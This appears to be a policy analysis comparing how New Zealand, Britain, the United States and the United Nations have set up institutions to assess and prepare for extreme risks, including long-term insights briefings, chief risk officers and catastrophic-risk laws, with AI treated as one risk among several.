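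The office could also calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose reserves of diesel and seed would cost NZ$40 million a year and prevent NZ$40 billion of damage in a year without summer. They break even at a yearly probability of

NZ$40 million ÷ NZ$40 billion = 0.1%.

An eruption on the scale of Tambora has an estimated 1-in-625 chance of happening each year, or 0.16%. If such an eruption would cause a year without summer, and if the reserves worked as well as assumed, that risk alone would justify buying them, even without agreement on the chance of nuclear war. If the estimates ran from 0.01% to 1%, the disagreement would matter, and the commissioner could recommend research to narrow it before the government spent the money.

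This method works less well for AI, because there is little agreement on how likely a catastrophe is or how much any precaution would help. The commissioner could still look for measures that are worthwhile for several reasons. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends using scenarios to find such "least-regrets" plans, and one of its techniques is "grim storytelling". Boyd and Wilson's suggestions for AI include keeping people in charge of critical systems and building networks in parts that would not all fail together. Both would also help in an ordinary software failure or a cyberattack, so ministers who think extinction by AI is absurd could still support them.

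Finally, the commissioner could ask its experts questions whose answers will be known within two or three years, and publish their scores. A very bad score would be a reason to give that expert's estimates less weight, although a good one would not prove that the expert can estimate the chance of extinction.

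## Britain, the United States and the United Nations from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 British critics of government planning identified much the same problems as Boyd and Wilson, but they wanted a chief risk officer rather than an officer of Parliament. In 2022 the United States passed a law requiring its executive branch to assess global catastrophic risk every ten years. Governments at the United Nations agreed in 2024 to take future generations into account, but later declined to fund an envoy for future generations.

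### Three lines of defence

The Future of Humanity Institute (2021), then a research centre at Oxford, based its plan on how banks and other large companies manage risk. The plan divides the work between three groups, or "lines of defence". *Future Proof*, a report from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommended the same approach that year.

- **Risk owners** manage each danger from day to day. The institute wanted eight new units for this inside departments, in areas including AI safety, biological security and the electricity grid.
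- **A chief risk officer**, with an Office for Risk Management, oversees the risk owners. This one person would be accountable for how well the whole government manages extreme risks.
- **Auditors**, in the usual corporate version, neither manage the risks nor oversee the managers. They check that everyone else is doing the job.

For solar storms, a unit in the energy department would make sure the grid had spare transformers. The chief risk officer would ask whether the unit had planned for a big enough storm, and whether the same money would do more good against pandemics. An auditor would count the transformers in the warehouse.

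A parliamentary commissioner would mostly do the auditor's job, plus some of the chief risk officer's work of comparing dangers. A country could therefore have both posts. The chief risk officer routinely sees government papers and can object to a bad plan before ministers approve it, but works for the people whose plans the job is to challenge.

A chief risk officer with the prime minister's backing could plausibly have fixed New Zealand's failure to follow up its own pandemic exercise before Covid-19 by telephoning the chief executives concerned. A commissioner could have made the failure public, which would have been slower but harder to ignore.

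The philosopher Toby Ord hoped that other countries would copy the British plan. He suggested in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* that chief risk officers from around the world meet annually to compare their risk assessments. He also wanted Britain to develop light structures through which members of the United Nations could deal with extreme risks, starting with Australia, Japan and New Zealand and perhaps leading to a treaty. Regular meetings might have led officials to examine why Switzerland and Britain had published such different odds of a volcanic eruption. A parliamentary commissioner could also attend them, but could not make commitments on New Zealand's behalf.

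### The House of Lords committee

The House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's Parliament, appointed a committee on risk planning in October 2020. The committee heard 85 witnesses and published its conclusions in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Its members read the "Official-Sensitive" version of the government's classified risk assessment and decided that much of it did not need to be secret.

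When the committee's chair introduced the report in the House of Lords in January 2023, he recalled the head of the government's emergency planning team saying before the pandemic that other countries regarded the British assessment as a gold standard. He contrasted the assessment's figure of up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus pandemic with the about 211,000 deaths that had followed.

Some of Britain's failures resemble New Zealand's. A subcommittee of British ministers had coordinated work on threats and hazards until the government suspended it in July 2019, about six months before Covid-19 arrived. New Zealand's Hazard Risk Board was also not meeting when the virus arrived. A British pandemic exercise called Cygnus had recommended a document setting out who would do what, and the House of Lords committee concluded that the government had not properly acted on this. The resemblance suggests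 that New Zealand's lapses were not due only to a few busy officials. However, the two countries have similar systems of government, so countries with different systems may not share these failures.

Secrecy made it difficult for outsiders to check the British assessment. The Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies that reviews parts of it, told the committee that some of its agencies lacked the security clearance to see everything they were supposed to review. Local emergency planners also struggled to get information. The committee wanted the government to publish by default and withhold only what would directly endanger national security, which is close to what Boyd and Wilson wanted for New Zealand.

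Its main institutional proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would assess how prepared Britain was, set standards, audit preparations and commission research. A standing council of experts would challenge its work. The office would also keep a digital library of lessons from every major exercise and emergency, so that new officials could learn from their predecessors' experience.

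The committee wanted a chief risk officer who was separate from departments and would judge how well they managed extreme risks. In the Oxford plan, the Future of Humanity Institute wanted the officer to be accountable for the government's management of those risks. The committee's office would both set standards and audit against them, so it would have some difficulty noticing that a standard was wrong. Boyd and Wilson's commissioner would have a similar problem.

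The committee chose a "non-departmental" body, which in Britain belongs to the executive but works at arm's length from ministers, rather like a New Zealand Crown entity. Several witnesses wanted more independence. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, asked for a statutory public body that would keep the subject in the media, "stir it up politically" and check every year whether the government had followed its recommendations. A parliamentary commissioner might do much the same, although the clerks and select committees who objected to advocacy in New Zealand would have disliked the political agitation.

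### Who controls the money

The committee rejected the simpler idea of a minister for resilience. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, told it that such a minister would be "starved of funds" and never senior enough to make the prime minister and the chancellor spend money on something that was not happening. This is a strong argument against relying on a minister, but it also weakens the case for the office the committee proposed, because an arm's-length body usually depends on the government for its budget and has no vote in Cabinet.

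The committee proposed a spending target for resilience, based on the capabilities that the new office considered necessary. It also wanted a register showing how quickly dams, bridges and power stations were wearing out. The office would not control the money, but the target would give it some influence over spending because a chancellor's failure to meet it would be public.

To support more spending, the committee cited research estimating that reducing disaster risk brings benefits worth about four times its cost on average. Some measures to adapt to climate change return ten times their cost or more. These figures support the case for flood defences, but an average across ordinary disasters is of little use in estimating the return on a food reserve for a volcanic winter. That return depends mostly on the probability of the eruption, which is disputed.

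The committee's best evidence for an auditor concerned a dam in Derbyshire. In August 2019 heavy rain damaged the spillway of Toddbrook Reservoir, and about 1,500 people had to leave the town below. The reservoir had complied fully with the law, but its spillway failed in a flood expected slightly more often than once a century, when it should have coped with one expected once in 10,000 years.

An auditor who checked only whether the owner had followed the rules would therefore have passed the dam. Police had a useful plan showing where the water would go and which roads to close, but no law required it, and the local emergency forum had paid for it with surplus money. The lesson for an office concerned with extreme risks is to test whether a precaution would work, as well as whether the document describing it has been filed.

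### What Britain adopted

In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK Government said it agreed with the "spirit" of the report and welcomed its recommendations. Airmic, a trade association for risk managers, reported that the government accepted many of them and promised to consider others.

Changes to the method of risk assessment are the easiest to trace. The committee had criticised the classified assessment for covering only the next two years and wanted it to cover five. By 2023 officials had adopted the five-year period for all risks except deliberate attacks. The committee had also complained that the old system handled slow-moving "chronic" risks badly, and Britain now assesses these separately. The government may have been planning some of these changes anyway.

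Other recommendations went further than changing the time window, which was easy and embarrassed nobody. The committee wanted officials to describe several scenarios for any disaster that could unfold in different ways, plot harm against vulnerability as well as likelihood, and look 15 years ahead for the rarest and most serious risks. It also wanted them to organise plans around common consequences, such as a long power cut, whatever the cause. The 2023 method kept the single scenario for each risk and the old matrix.

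In July 2024, Heather Hallett, the retired judge chairing the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, recommended in its first report an independent statutory body that would advise governments on preparing for emergencies affecting the whole of society and assess their readiness. She wanted an interim version within a year. The Lords committee had proposed something very similar two and a half years earlier, with far less evidence about the pandemic. New Zealand's royal commission on Covid-19 preferred a stronger function at the centre of government.

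The body Hallett proposed would have been independent by law, but its main purpose was to advise governments. A parliamentary commissioner would do similar work for Parliament. In practice, the two would differ in who appoints the head, who sets the budget and who can demand an explanation when ministers do nothing. The British government published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025, alongside its analysis of chronic risks. Such a plan can bring departments together quickly, but the ministers who write it also decide whether it has succeeded.

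### The American law of 2022

The United States went further than Britain in one respect by writing global catastrophic risk into law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act took effect in December 2022 as part of a much larger defence act. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Unlike Boyd and Wilson's definition, this one sets no threshold of deaths or dollars.

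The American legal definition of existential risk covers only human extinction. It is narrower than definitions based on humanity's "potential", and would exclude a permanent worldwide tyranny. Officials can therefore assess risks such as supervolcanoes without taking a view on what people should do in the far future.

The Act sets out a sequence of work.

1. The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate an assessment. They have to involve senior officials from a list that runs from the Pentagon and the FBI to NASA and the Geological Survey.
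2. The secretary reports to four committees of Congress within a year, and every ten years after that.
3. Federal agencies add a strategy to their operational plans for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe.
4. They test the strategy in a national exercise.

The strategy and the exercise are the most interesting part for a country like New Zealand. Both deal with how people would eat and stay safe after a disaster, a problem officials can work on even when they disagree about the disaster's cause or likelihood. The Planning Council's 1980s study of nuclear war started from much the same question.

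Congress had considered a more permanent arrangement. According to *Senate Report 117-254* (2022), the original bill would have created an interagency committee to assess the risks and report on whether the government's plans to keep operating were adequate for each one. The final law's section on the assessment instead gives the job of coordinating it to two existing officials, who must divide their attention between global catastrophe and their other responsibilities, including hurricanes, border security and terrorism.

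The officials turned to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the department. RAND published the center's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the law's deadline for the first report to Congress. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, it describes the causes and uncertainties, whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade, and, where feasible, its likelihood and consequences.

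According to RAND, the overall risk had been increasing in recent years and appeared likely to keep increasing over the next decade. It expected no change in the risk from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets. The study deliberately did not focus on probabilities, but it is possible to tell that a total is rising without knowing its size if some of its parts are growing and none is shrinking.

However, such a trend helps very little with spending decisions. If Congress had another $100 million for preparedness, it could not decide where to spend it just by knowing that the risk from pandemics is rising and the risk from eruptions is steady. The steady risk might be larger, or much cheaper to reduce. The assessment covers six dangers using a common set of questions, but it does not rank them.

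Ten years is also much too long a gap for AI, given that ChatGPT had been public for less than a month when the Act became law. The gap hardly matters for asteroids, whose behaviour will be much the same in 2033 as it was in 2023. Officials may update their assessment sooner, but the law does not require them to.

PolicyRisk (2026), a guide to American policy, still lists the Act's provisions as current law, which shows only that Congress has not repealed them. The Act's list of officials to consult includes the head of USAID, the foreign aid agency, which stopped delivering aid in July 2025 when the State Department took over its remaining programmes. When a duty falls due only once a decade, the people and offices it depends on can easily be gone by the time it is next due.

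The American arrangement has better access than a parliamentary commissioner would to the agencies that would have to act, and its reports also go to the legislature. But no one works on the subject full-time. During the many years between reports, a commissioner would at least keep asking what had happened to the strategy.

### The envoy the United Nations did not appoint

International bodies should in theory matter most for extreme risks, because each country gains by leaving prevention to the others. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set out a programme in *Our Common Agenda* in 2021. A later United Nations policy brief turned part of it into four proposals: an envoy for future generations, better use of foresight and science, a declaration of duties to future people, and a forum for governments to discuss how they were carrying out those duties. The United Nations University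 traces earlier versions of the envoy proposal to the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report on sustainable development.

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future and its annex, the Declaration on Future Generations, in September 2024. They "took note" of the secretary-general's plan for an envoy, wording that commits them to little. Tilbury (2026) calls progress since then "decidedly mixed" in *Future Generations in Global Governance*. Daniella Tilbury is a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, so she is unlikely to be hostile to such posts.

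In October 2024 a senior UN official said that Guterres intended to appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". But in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post, which was missing from the proposed budget for 2026. Staff had finished the job description and costings by July. The UN page that tracks the promise, *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and its reform programme, UN80.

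Supporters have continued to press for an envoy. The United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* argues that the envoy could push those reforms beyond short-term fixes. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, from the School of International Futures (SOIF), suggests funding the post with philanthropic money. That would bypass the budget committee, but the envoy would then depend on donors, who can lose interest faster than governments and answer to no electorate. It would also relieve member states of responsibility for a principle they had signed up to only recently.

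Even with funding, the envoy would have been a weak counterpart to a commissioner. According to the proposed job description, the envoy would help countries apply the declaration, encourage UN agencies to use it and take part in negotiations. These are advocacy tasks, and none involves summoning officials or inspecting plans. Nearly 200 governments might not tolerate a stronger role.

Less visible work has continued. UN agencies are supposed to name "focal points", members of staff who encourage long-term thinking among their colleagues. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31* set a deadline of June 2026 for a network of focal points and listed the task as in progress. In August Tilbury still called the network "incoming". She thinks such routine changes may matter as much as the envoy, which is possible, though people tend to say this about whichever part of a programme is still going ahead.

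Guterres's plans for responding to disasters also shrank. He had proposed an Emergency Platform for shocks that affect much of the world at once. The United Nations brief on it specified that this would be a set of protocols for use when needed, not a standing body. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* warned that the platform's effect would depend on who could trigger it, what resources countries committed and whether they were willing to cooperate.

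In the final pact, member states ask the secretary-general to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, within existing authorities and in consultation with them. By mid-2025 an internal team had met and written a short paper, and consultations were due to follow later that year, according to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*. Protocols could still be useful in a food crisis or a pandemic because they would avoid the first few days of argument over who should call a meeting, but they would not help prevent the crisis.

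Governments reviewed the whole pact on 14 July 2026. The IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, reported discussions of development finance, water, energy, AI and UN reform, with future generations as one subject among many. Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed drew attention to the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which had disrupted supplies of energy, food and fertiliser. A formal review of the declaration is due in 2028, but there is not yet an envoy to report to it.

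### A survey is not a risk assessment

The United Nations has produced two global rankings of risks in two years. The first (United Nations, 2024) came from an online survey of more than 1,100 people in governments, business, academia and civil society across 136 countries. Respondents rated 28 risks for likelihood and severity, and said how well prepared international institutions were for each.

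The results differ sharply from Boyd and Wilson's list. Failure to act on climate change ranked first, followed by large-scale pollution. Weapons of mass destruction ranked 16th and AI 17th. Events in space, which included solar storms and asteroid impacts, ranked last, though respondents thought the world was least prepared for them. The survey grouped volcanoes with earthquakes and extreme weather, so huge eruptions had no separate entry.

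Part of the difference comes from the question, which asked respondents about harm to "a large portion of humanity". Air pollution fits that description, though it doesn't kill anywhere near a tenth of the world's population at once. The scores were also close together, with 32.6 for the risk in tenth place and 30.4 for the one in 20th, so a small change of opinion could move a risk half a dozen places. The exact order is therefore a weak guide for planning a budget.

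The second survey, published in September 2026, had 1,300 respondents. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk, and that 36% expected it within a year. The first survey's definition of large-scale war included wars inside a single country. If the second survey used the same definition, the 36% were not necessarily predicting a world war.

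The United Nations found that the perceived importance of new pandemics and other biological risks had fallen more than that of any other danger, and noted that attention had shifted in the six years since Covid-19. There is no obvious reason to think the danger itself has fallen as much.

Wiener would predict this drop in concern as memories of the last pandemic fade. The two surveys did not necessarily question the same people, so some of the drop may reflect who answered. Even so, a ranking based on perceptions will tend to follow the news. A commissioner can use it to see which risks the public and officials are starting to forget, but it should not be the basis for funding decisions.

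### Bodies for a single risk

Governments have often found it easier to create an institution for one danger than for all of them. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department and tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In the United States, members of Congress proposed bills in 2026 to create a regulator for the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems.

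A specialist body has advantages over a commissioner who covers all extreme risks. It can hire people who understand the technology, and it gets answers quickly, since a test of an AI system takes weeks while a volcanic forecast may take centuries to check. A regulator can also have the power to stop an activity. No parliamentary commissioner in New Zealand could order a company in California to hold back a product, so the office should not be designed as though it could.

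A specialist body may well do more to reduce the risk from AI than a small office covering all extreme risks would. But it cannot decide whether the next million dollars should go to AI or to pandemics, because its staff know only one of the two subjects and have every reason to think it neglected. A collection of specialist bodies may also leave some risks uncovered. Companies build AI, so there is someone to regulate and someone to lobby. A volcanic winter has no industry and no obvious constituency, so it could easily end up without an institute.

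Separate bodies can also each turn down a precaution that would be worth buying for all of them together. For example, a backup communications network might cost NZ$30 million a year and reduce the expected annual losses from three dangers.

| Danger | Expected annual loss avoided |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | NZ$12 million |
| Solar storm | NZ$15 million |
| Nuclear war abroad | NZ$10 million |
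| Total, if the savings do not overlap | NZ$37 million |

An AI institute that compared the network's NZ$30 million cost with its own NZ$12 million saving would decline to fund it. A space weather centre and a civil defence agency would also decline, each correctly on its own figures. Only someone who added up all three bodies' savings would see that the network saves NZ$7 million a year more than it costs. The three could in principle share the cost, but somebody has to notice the opportunity and call the meeting.

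The chief risk officer in the Oxford plan, the Lords committee's office or a parliamentary commissioner could compare extreme risks with one another. The American assessment comes close to doing this once a decade, and the UN envoy would not have done it. Specialist bodies do not make this comparison either, but an all-risk office that could use estimates from good AI, health and climate institutes would need fewer experts of its own. It could spend its time checking that the institutes' figures were comparable and looking for dangers that none of them covered. New Zealand could take climate estimates from its Climate Change Commission, but it would have to get most of its AI estimates from abroad.

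## New Zealand's long-term insights briefings from 2020 to 2026

In the Public Service Act 2020, New Zealand's Parliament required government departments to publish regular reports on the future, called "long-term insights briefings". The United States passed its law on global catastrophic risk two years later. The McGuinness Institute (2021) called the briefings New Zealand's first foresight instrument since the Commission for the Future in 1976. The requirement remained in its original form for less than six years.

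### What the 2020 Act required

Every department's chief executive had to give the responsible minister a briefing at least once every three years. It had to describe medium- and long-term trends, risks and opportunities for New Zealand and provide impartial analysis of them, including policy options. The chief executive consulted the public twice, first on the topic and then on a draft. The minister had to present the finished briefing to the House of Representatives, and a select committee examined it.

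Chief executives prepared the briefings independently of ministers and did not need approval for the topic or contents. But a briefing could only set out the strengths and weaknesses of each option, not recommend one. Ministers also did not have to reply, so they could receive a warning and do nothing about it. Menzies, Jackson and Boston (2024) explain both limits as ways to avoid conflict between chief executives and ministers.

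The Act set no time horizon. DPMC, which oversaw the process, recommended looking at least ten years ahead and offered training in foresight methods, but departments had to pay for the briefings from existing budgets. The Cabinet Office's official guide (2024) calls the briefings "think pieces" that should encourage public debate.

Boyd and Wilson welcomed the briefings in 2021 but noted that a briefing did not have to cover a department's whole field and could leave out problems that officials were already working on. Writing for the Public Health Communication Centre, they wanted an independent body to combine the briefings and set priorities, which their proposed commissioner could help with. They also suggested topics for the Ministry of Health, including pandemic preparedness, bioweapons, antibiotic resistance and precision health, which means predicting, preventing and treating disease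 more exactly. The ministry chose precision health, a surprising choice during a pandemic.

### The first round

According to the Cabinet Office, departments produced 19 briefings, four of them jointly, on topics ranging from imprisonment to blockchain. No briefing was mainly about pandemics, volcanic eruptions or nuclear war. The one on national security, which DPMC wrote with six other agencies, came closest. Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, acknowledge that this briefing recognised the danger to New Zealand from distant conflicts. They object that it treated the danger as part of a general decline in international order and did not work out what a long break in trade or energy supplies would do to the country.

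Menzies and his co-authors compared the briefings' topics with the World Economic Forum's ten main risks for 2023 and found that only three of those risks had been the focus of a briefing. No briefing focused on natural disasters, although the Treasury considered how a major earthquake would affect public finances, and four briefings discussed shocks of some kind. The Ministry for Primary Industries wrote about changing tastes in food when it could have examined threats to the world's food supply.

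Menzies and colleagues attribute some of this caution to chief executives, who need a good working relationship with their ministers and mostly avoided sensitive subjects. The Treasury was an exception, since it discussed a capital gains tax. The way departments chose their topics explains why the briefings left out volcanic winters better than caution does, because a briefing on one would hardly embarrass a minister. Each department looked for a subject within its own field, so none was the obvious one to write about a danger that spanned several fields.

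Fourteen briefings used at least one foresight technique, but only four developed scenarios. Most relied on trends, which can help estimate how many people will be over 80 in 2050 but are nearly useless for anticipating an event that has not happened for two centuries. The briefings mentioned 41 forces that could change the country's future, but discussed how only 11 of them interact with other forces.

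Parliament's select committees had examined 17 briefings by August 2023, but Menzies and his co-authors call most of these reviews "perfunctory". They found no sign that a committee had asked the Auditor-General or academics for independent advice. The committees made few recommendations, and a typical one was that the House take note of the report. The House did not debate any of the reports before the 2023 election.

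Timing was partly to blame. Parliament had wanted the briefings by 30 June 2022, in the middle of its term, but many departments missed the date and nine delivered theirs in 2023. A review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023) also found that committees were too busy to report within 90 days.

DPMC reviewed only the process and stated that it had not assessed the quality of the briefings or their possible influence on policy. Menzies and his co-authors assessed both and found "minimal impact" on public debate and policy. Their verdict was unfavourable even though they wanted the idea to work: all of them had advised officials on the briefings, and Boston had taken part in the consultations that led to the duty. However, they wrote less than a year after the last briefings appeared, and they admit that influence on officials' thinking is hard to detect. Inland Revenue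 told a committee that it had found the exercise extremely useful.

In *Think Piece 41*, Jackson (2024) proposed starting the next round with a single scan of the future that every department could use. The joint evaluation went further, suggesting fewer briefings, grouped by sector, with a foresight unit at the centre of government and help for select committees from the Auditor-General's staff. Departments had sometimes asked the same people for their views at about the same time, and many of the officials who wrote the first briefings did not want to do it again.

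### The 2025 draft on hazards

The second round of briefings focused more on shocks. In its 2025 briefing, the Treasury said governments should save money between crises, according to Scoop's *Te Ara Mokopuna* (2025). In August 2025 DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment published a draft on disasters, *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025).

The draft described six hazards: pandemics, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic activity, severe weather and space weather. It argued that delaying preparation would cost far more than paying for it now, and set out the trade-offs. For example, spare stocks keep goods available during a crisis but raise costs for small businesses, and strict planning rules keep people out of danger but stop some of them living where they want.

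The draft also gave probabilities and death tolls for several events. Multiplying each event's probability by its death toll gives an estimate of expected deaths per year, which the draft did not calculate.

| Event | Yearly probability | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder pandemic | 1 in 25 | 15,000–27,000 | 600–1,080 |
| Severe pandemic | 1 in 200 | 375,000–450,000 | 1,875–2,250 |
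| Tsunami | 1 in 500 | 33,000 | 66 |

The pandemic figures assume that nobody does anything to limit the disease, so they overstate the likely toll. Even if precautions prevented nine deaths in ten, the severe pandemic would still cause about three times as many expected deaths as the tsunami. Without precautions, it would kill about 7–8.5% of New Zealanders. If the toll were similar in other countries, the pandemic would come close to Boyd and Wilson's threshold for a global catastrophe, so the draft had not ignored extreme risks altogether.

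### What Boyd and Wilson thought was missing

In their November 2025 *Policy Quarterly* article, Boyd and Wilson (2025) praised the draft for moving from disaster response towards preparation and for treating catastrophic hazards as possible. They objected mainly that it concentrated on familiar local dangers. It left out nuclear war, eruptions abroad large enough to cool the climate, engineered pandemics and failures of advanced AI.

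They argue that each of these risks would probably start overseas and could stop the trade that brings New Zealand fuel, medicines and spare parts. After an earthquake in Wellington, New Zealand could expect help from Australia, but after a nuclear war Australia might have none to give. A country that plans only for local disasters may therefore wrongly assume that outside help will come.

The article also uses a "stress–trigger–crisis" model, in which a sudden event does more damage because slower pressures have already weakened the world's systems. Boyd and Wilson list 14 such pressures, including great-power rivalry, economic inequality and the world's dependence on a few large food exporters. If an eruption in Indonesia then covered South-East Asian ports with ash, the loss of shipping could turn a regional disaster into a global food crisis. The model is a sensible reminder to look at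 combinations of risks. However, with 14 pressures to choose from, an analyst could fit almost any crisis to it afterwards, so it is less useful for deciding which combination to prepare for first.

Their practical recommendations do not depend on the model. They want a law that defines basic needs, such as water, food and energy, and requires the government to ensure they are met during a global catastrophe. They also want "Plan B" systems that would provide a bare minimum if the main ones failed, including local biofuel and ships that could still link the two main islands. They also propose a parliamentary commissioner, this time with a chief risk officer as an alternative.

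The officials could partly defend these omissions because they wrote the draft for the National Hazards Board, while a separate board dealt with security threats. This division explains why the draft omitted nuclear war and engineered pathogens, but it is also an example of the separation between departments that Boyd and Wilson had criticised since 2021. It does not explain why the draft omitted volcanic winter, since an eruption in Indonesia is as much a natural hazard as one in Auckland.

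### What changed in the final version

Officials corrected that omission in the final *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), published in November. It says that eruptions on the scale of Tambora occur once or twice every thousand years and can cause prolonged global cooling, widespread crop failures and damage to supply chains.

Other changes include a new section on New Zealand's strengths, such as its food production, renewable energy and island borders, and a definition of resilience that now includes preventing harm. The text now mentions access to food, shelter, water and electricity during a crisis, and gives an Auckland citizens' assembly on water supply as an example of how the public could help with difficult choices. An annex lists the risks in the national risk register.

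Boyd and Wilson had asked for several of these changes in a submission on the draft, and later called the final version "substantially better". Their article came out in the same month as the final briefing, so any influence they had probably came through the submission. Others may have asked for the same changes.

The briefing is still about hazards, so its main text omits nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The annex only partly fills the gap. Its entry on armed conflict covers wars to which New Zealand decides to commit its own forces, so a nuclear war between other countries would fit better under "major trade disruption". The entry on new technologies mentions the malicious use of biotechnology and AI, but not an AI system that escapes control. The volcanic entry still lists only local effects, even though the main text now describes a volcanic winter. The annex gives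 no probabilities, scenarios or plans for any risk.

Boyd and Wilson also pointed out that vehicle fuel appears only in a phrase in the annex. This gap looked serious within months, when conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies. They proposed publishing a list of possible precautions alongside the list of risks, so that people could also discuss which precautions to buy.

The final briefing listed planning for catastrophic risks as one of three priorities for DPMC's work on national risks over the following year. By the time it appeared, the government had replaced the National Hazards Board with new arrangements. Parliament's Environment Committee examined the briefing in February 2026, according to DPMC.

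### From many briefings to one

By then the government was already replacing the whole system. It had announced changes to the Public Service Act on 1 April 2025 (Public Service Commission, 2026). Parliament passed the *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* on 27 May 2026, and it came into force on 3 June. The Act covers much more than the briefings, including how the government appoints chief executives and assesses their work.

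| | 2020 Act as passed | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Each department's chief executive | DPMC's chief executive |
| Minimum frequency | Every three years | Every three years |
| First recipient | The responsible minister | The prime minister and the minister for the public service |
| Public consultation | On the topic and the draft | On the draft |
| Can recommend a policy | No | No |

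Opponents described this as a cut from 34 briefings to one. Thirty-four agencies had a duty to produce briefings, but some had worked together, so the first round had produced only 19.

The Act also requires DPMC to issue guidance to other departments on long-term thinking. Chief executives must advise their ministers on the long-term effects of policies, but they don't have to publish that advice. A separate section requires each agency to have arrangements for delivering its critical services during and after any disruption. The Public Service Commissioner, who oversees the chief executives, can ask to see an agency's plan. This duty replaces a similar one in the emergency management law and would apply in a volcanic winter as well as in a flood.

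### The arguments over the change

RNZ's *Public Service Amendment Bill reignites diversity debate* reported that Judith Collins, then minister for the public service, described the bill as going "back to basics". The Governance and Administration Committee's November 2025 report to the House, *Public Service Amendment Bill*, gives the fuller case for a single briefing. The committee's majority thought that some briefings had overlapped or offered limited value. It also removed the consultation on the briefing's topic, because DPMC's review had found that two rounds of consultation added time and cost.

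The independent evaluation by Menzies and his co-authors supports part of this case. They had also found duplication, weak coordination and tired officials, and had recommended fewer briefings, but not a reduction to only one.

David Wilson, the clerk of the House, was mainly concerned about the effect on Parliament. Almost every select committee had received a briefing in its own field, and he told the committee that losing the briefings would make it harder for members to examine the government's long-term performance. He accepted that the process needed better coordination. RNZ's *MPs hear submissions on Public Service Bill* (2025) reports that he proposed keeping the departments' duty and letting DPMC coordinate them. Committees had made little use of their briefings in the first round, which weakens his argument a little, though this was partly because briefings arrived late and deadlines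 were short.

The Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group that campaigns against wasteful public spending, thought that cutting the briefings to a single report would dilute specialist knowledge and make it harder to hold governments to account. Its *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings* proposed a middle course in which departments would write joint briefings for each sector and DPMC would coordinate them. Menzies and his co-authors had suggested something similar.

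The main public service union, the Public Service Association, opposed the bill more broadly. Its representative Fleur Fitzsimons (2025) called it "reckless" to tell chief executives not to focus on the long-term public interest. The Act removed that phrase from the stated purpose of the public service, but it does not forbid anyone from considering the long term, and it makes chief executives responsible for giving advice on it. The union's criticism is more convincing as a concern about what the public can see, since that advice goes to ministers.

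Of the 94 people and groups who made submissions, 68 (72%) opposed the bill, five supported it, seven partly supported it and 14 did not state a position. Most submissions focused on the removal of the diversity requirements, so these figures do not measure opinion on the briefings. However, the committee did identify the long-term focus of the public service as one of the main themes.

Labour members of the committee doubted that departments would go on producing briefings once they no longer had to. At a hearing in March 2026, Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, said his agency would do the underlying work whether or not the law required it. His deputy chief executive, Hugo Vitalis, suggested that public consultation and scrutiny by Parliament made a briefing different, according to RNZ's *MPs put public service integrity under the microscope* (2026). If both are right, departments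 will keep thinking about the future, but the public and Parliament will find it harder to correct them.

### Whether one briefing suits extreme risks better

A single briefing has an advantage for extreme risks because one author can compare them all by the same method, as Boyd and Wilson had wanted since 2021. The 19 separate briefings of the first round did not include such a comparison, and DPMC helped to write the one that came closest to covering extreme risks.

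But the law does not require the comparison. DPMC could devote its next briefing entirely to the ageing population and still comply. The public would then get one topic every three years where it used to get 19, and extreme risks might not come up for decades. Parliament could have prevented this by requiring each briefing to include a ranked assessment of the most serious national risks.

Public comments on the hazards draft could add only risks that fitted the subject officials had chosen, which included a volcanic winter but not nuclear war. This limit is more likely to matter under the new law, which drops the consultation on the topic. The public's first guaranteed say now comes after DPMC has chosen the topic.

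The new author also works closely with the prime minister. The Act requires DPMC's chief executive to prepare the briefing "independently of all Ministers", but it also gives ministers more influence over chief executives' careers. The Public Service Commissioner must now consult the appropriate minister, and have regard to any recommendations, when setting a chief executive's targets and reviewing performance. A chief executive who writes an unwelcome briefing could therefore have reason to worry about the next review, despite being legally independent. This matters most for a danger the government has chosen not to prepare for, such as a long fuel shortage.

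Departmental chief executives had similar reasons for caution under the old system, but there were more of them. Suppose each of 19 authors had a 5% chance of raising a subject that ministers would rather avoid, and each decided independently. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%.

With a single author it is 5%. The real difference would be smaller, because the authors all worked for the same government and so did not decide independently.

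The Taxpayers' Union's compromise would probably have suited extreme risks better than either system. DPMC could have assessed the risks together, and five or six groups of departments could have worked out how each risk would affect food, health or energy. Several select committees would still have received a briefing on their own subjects.

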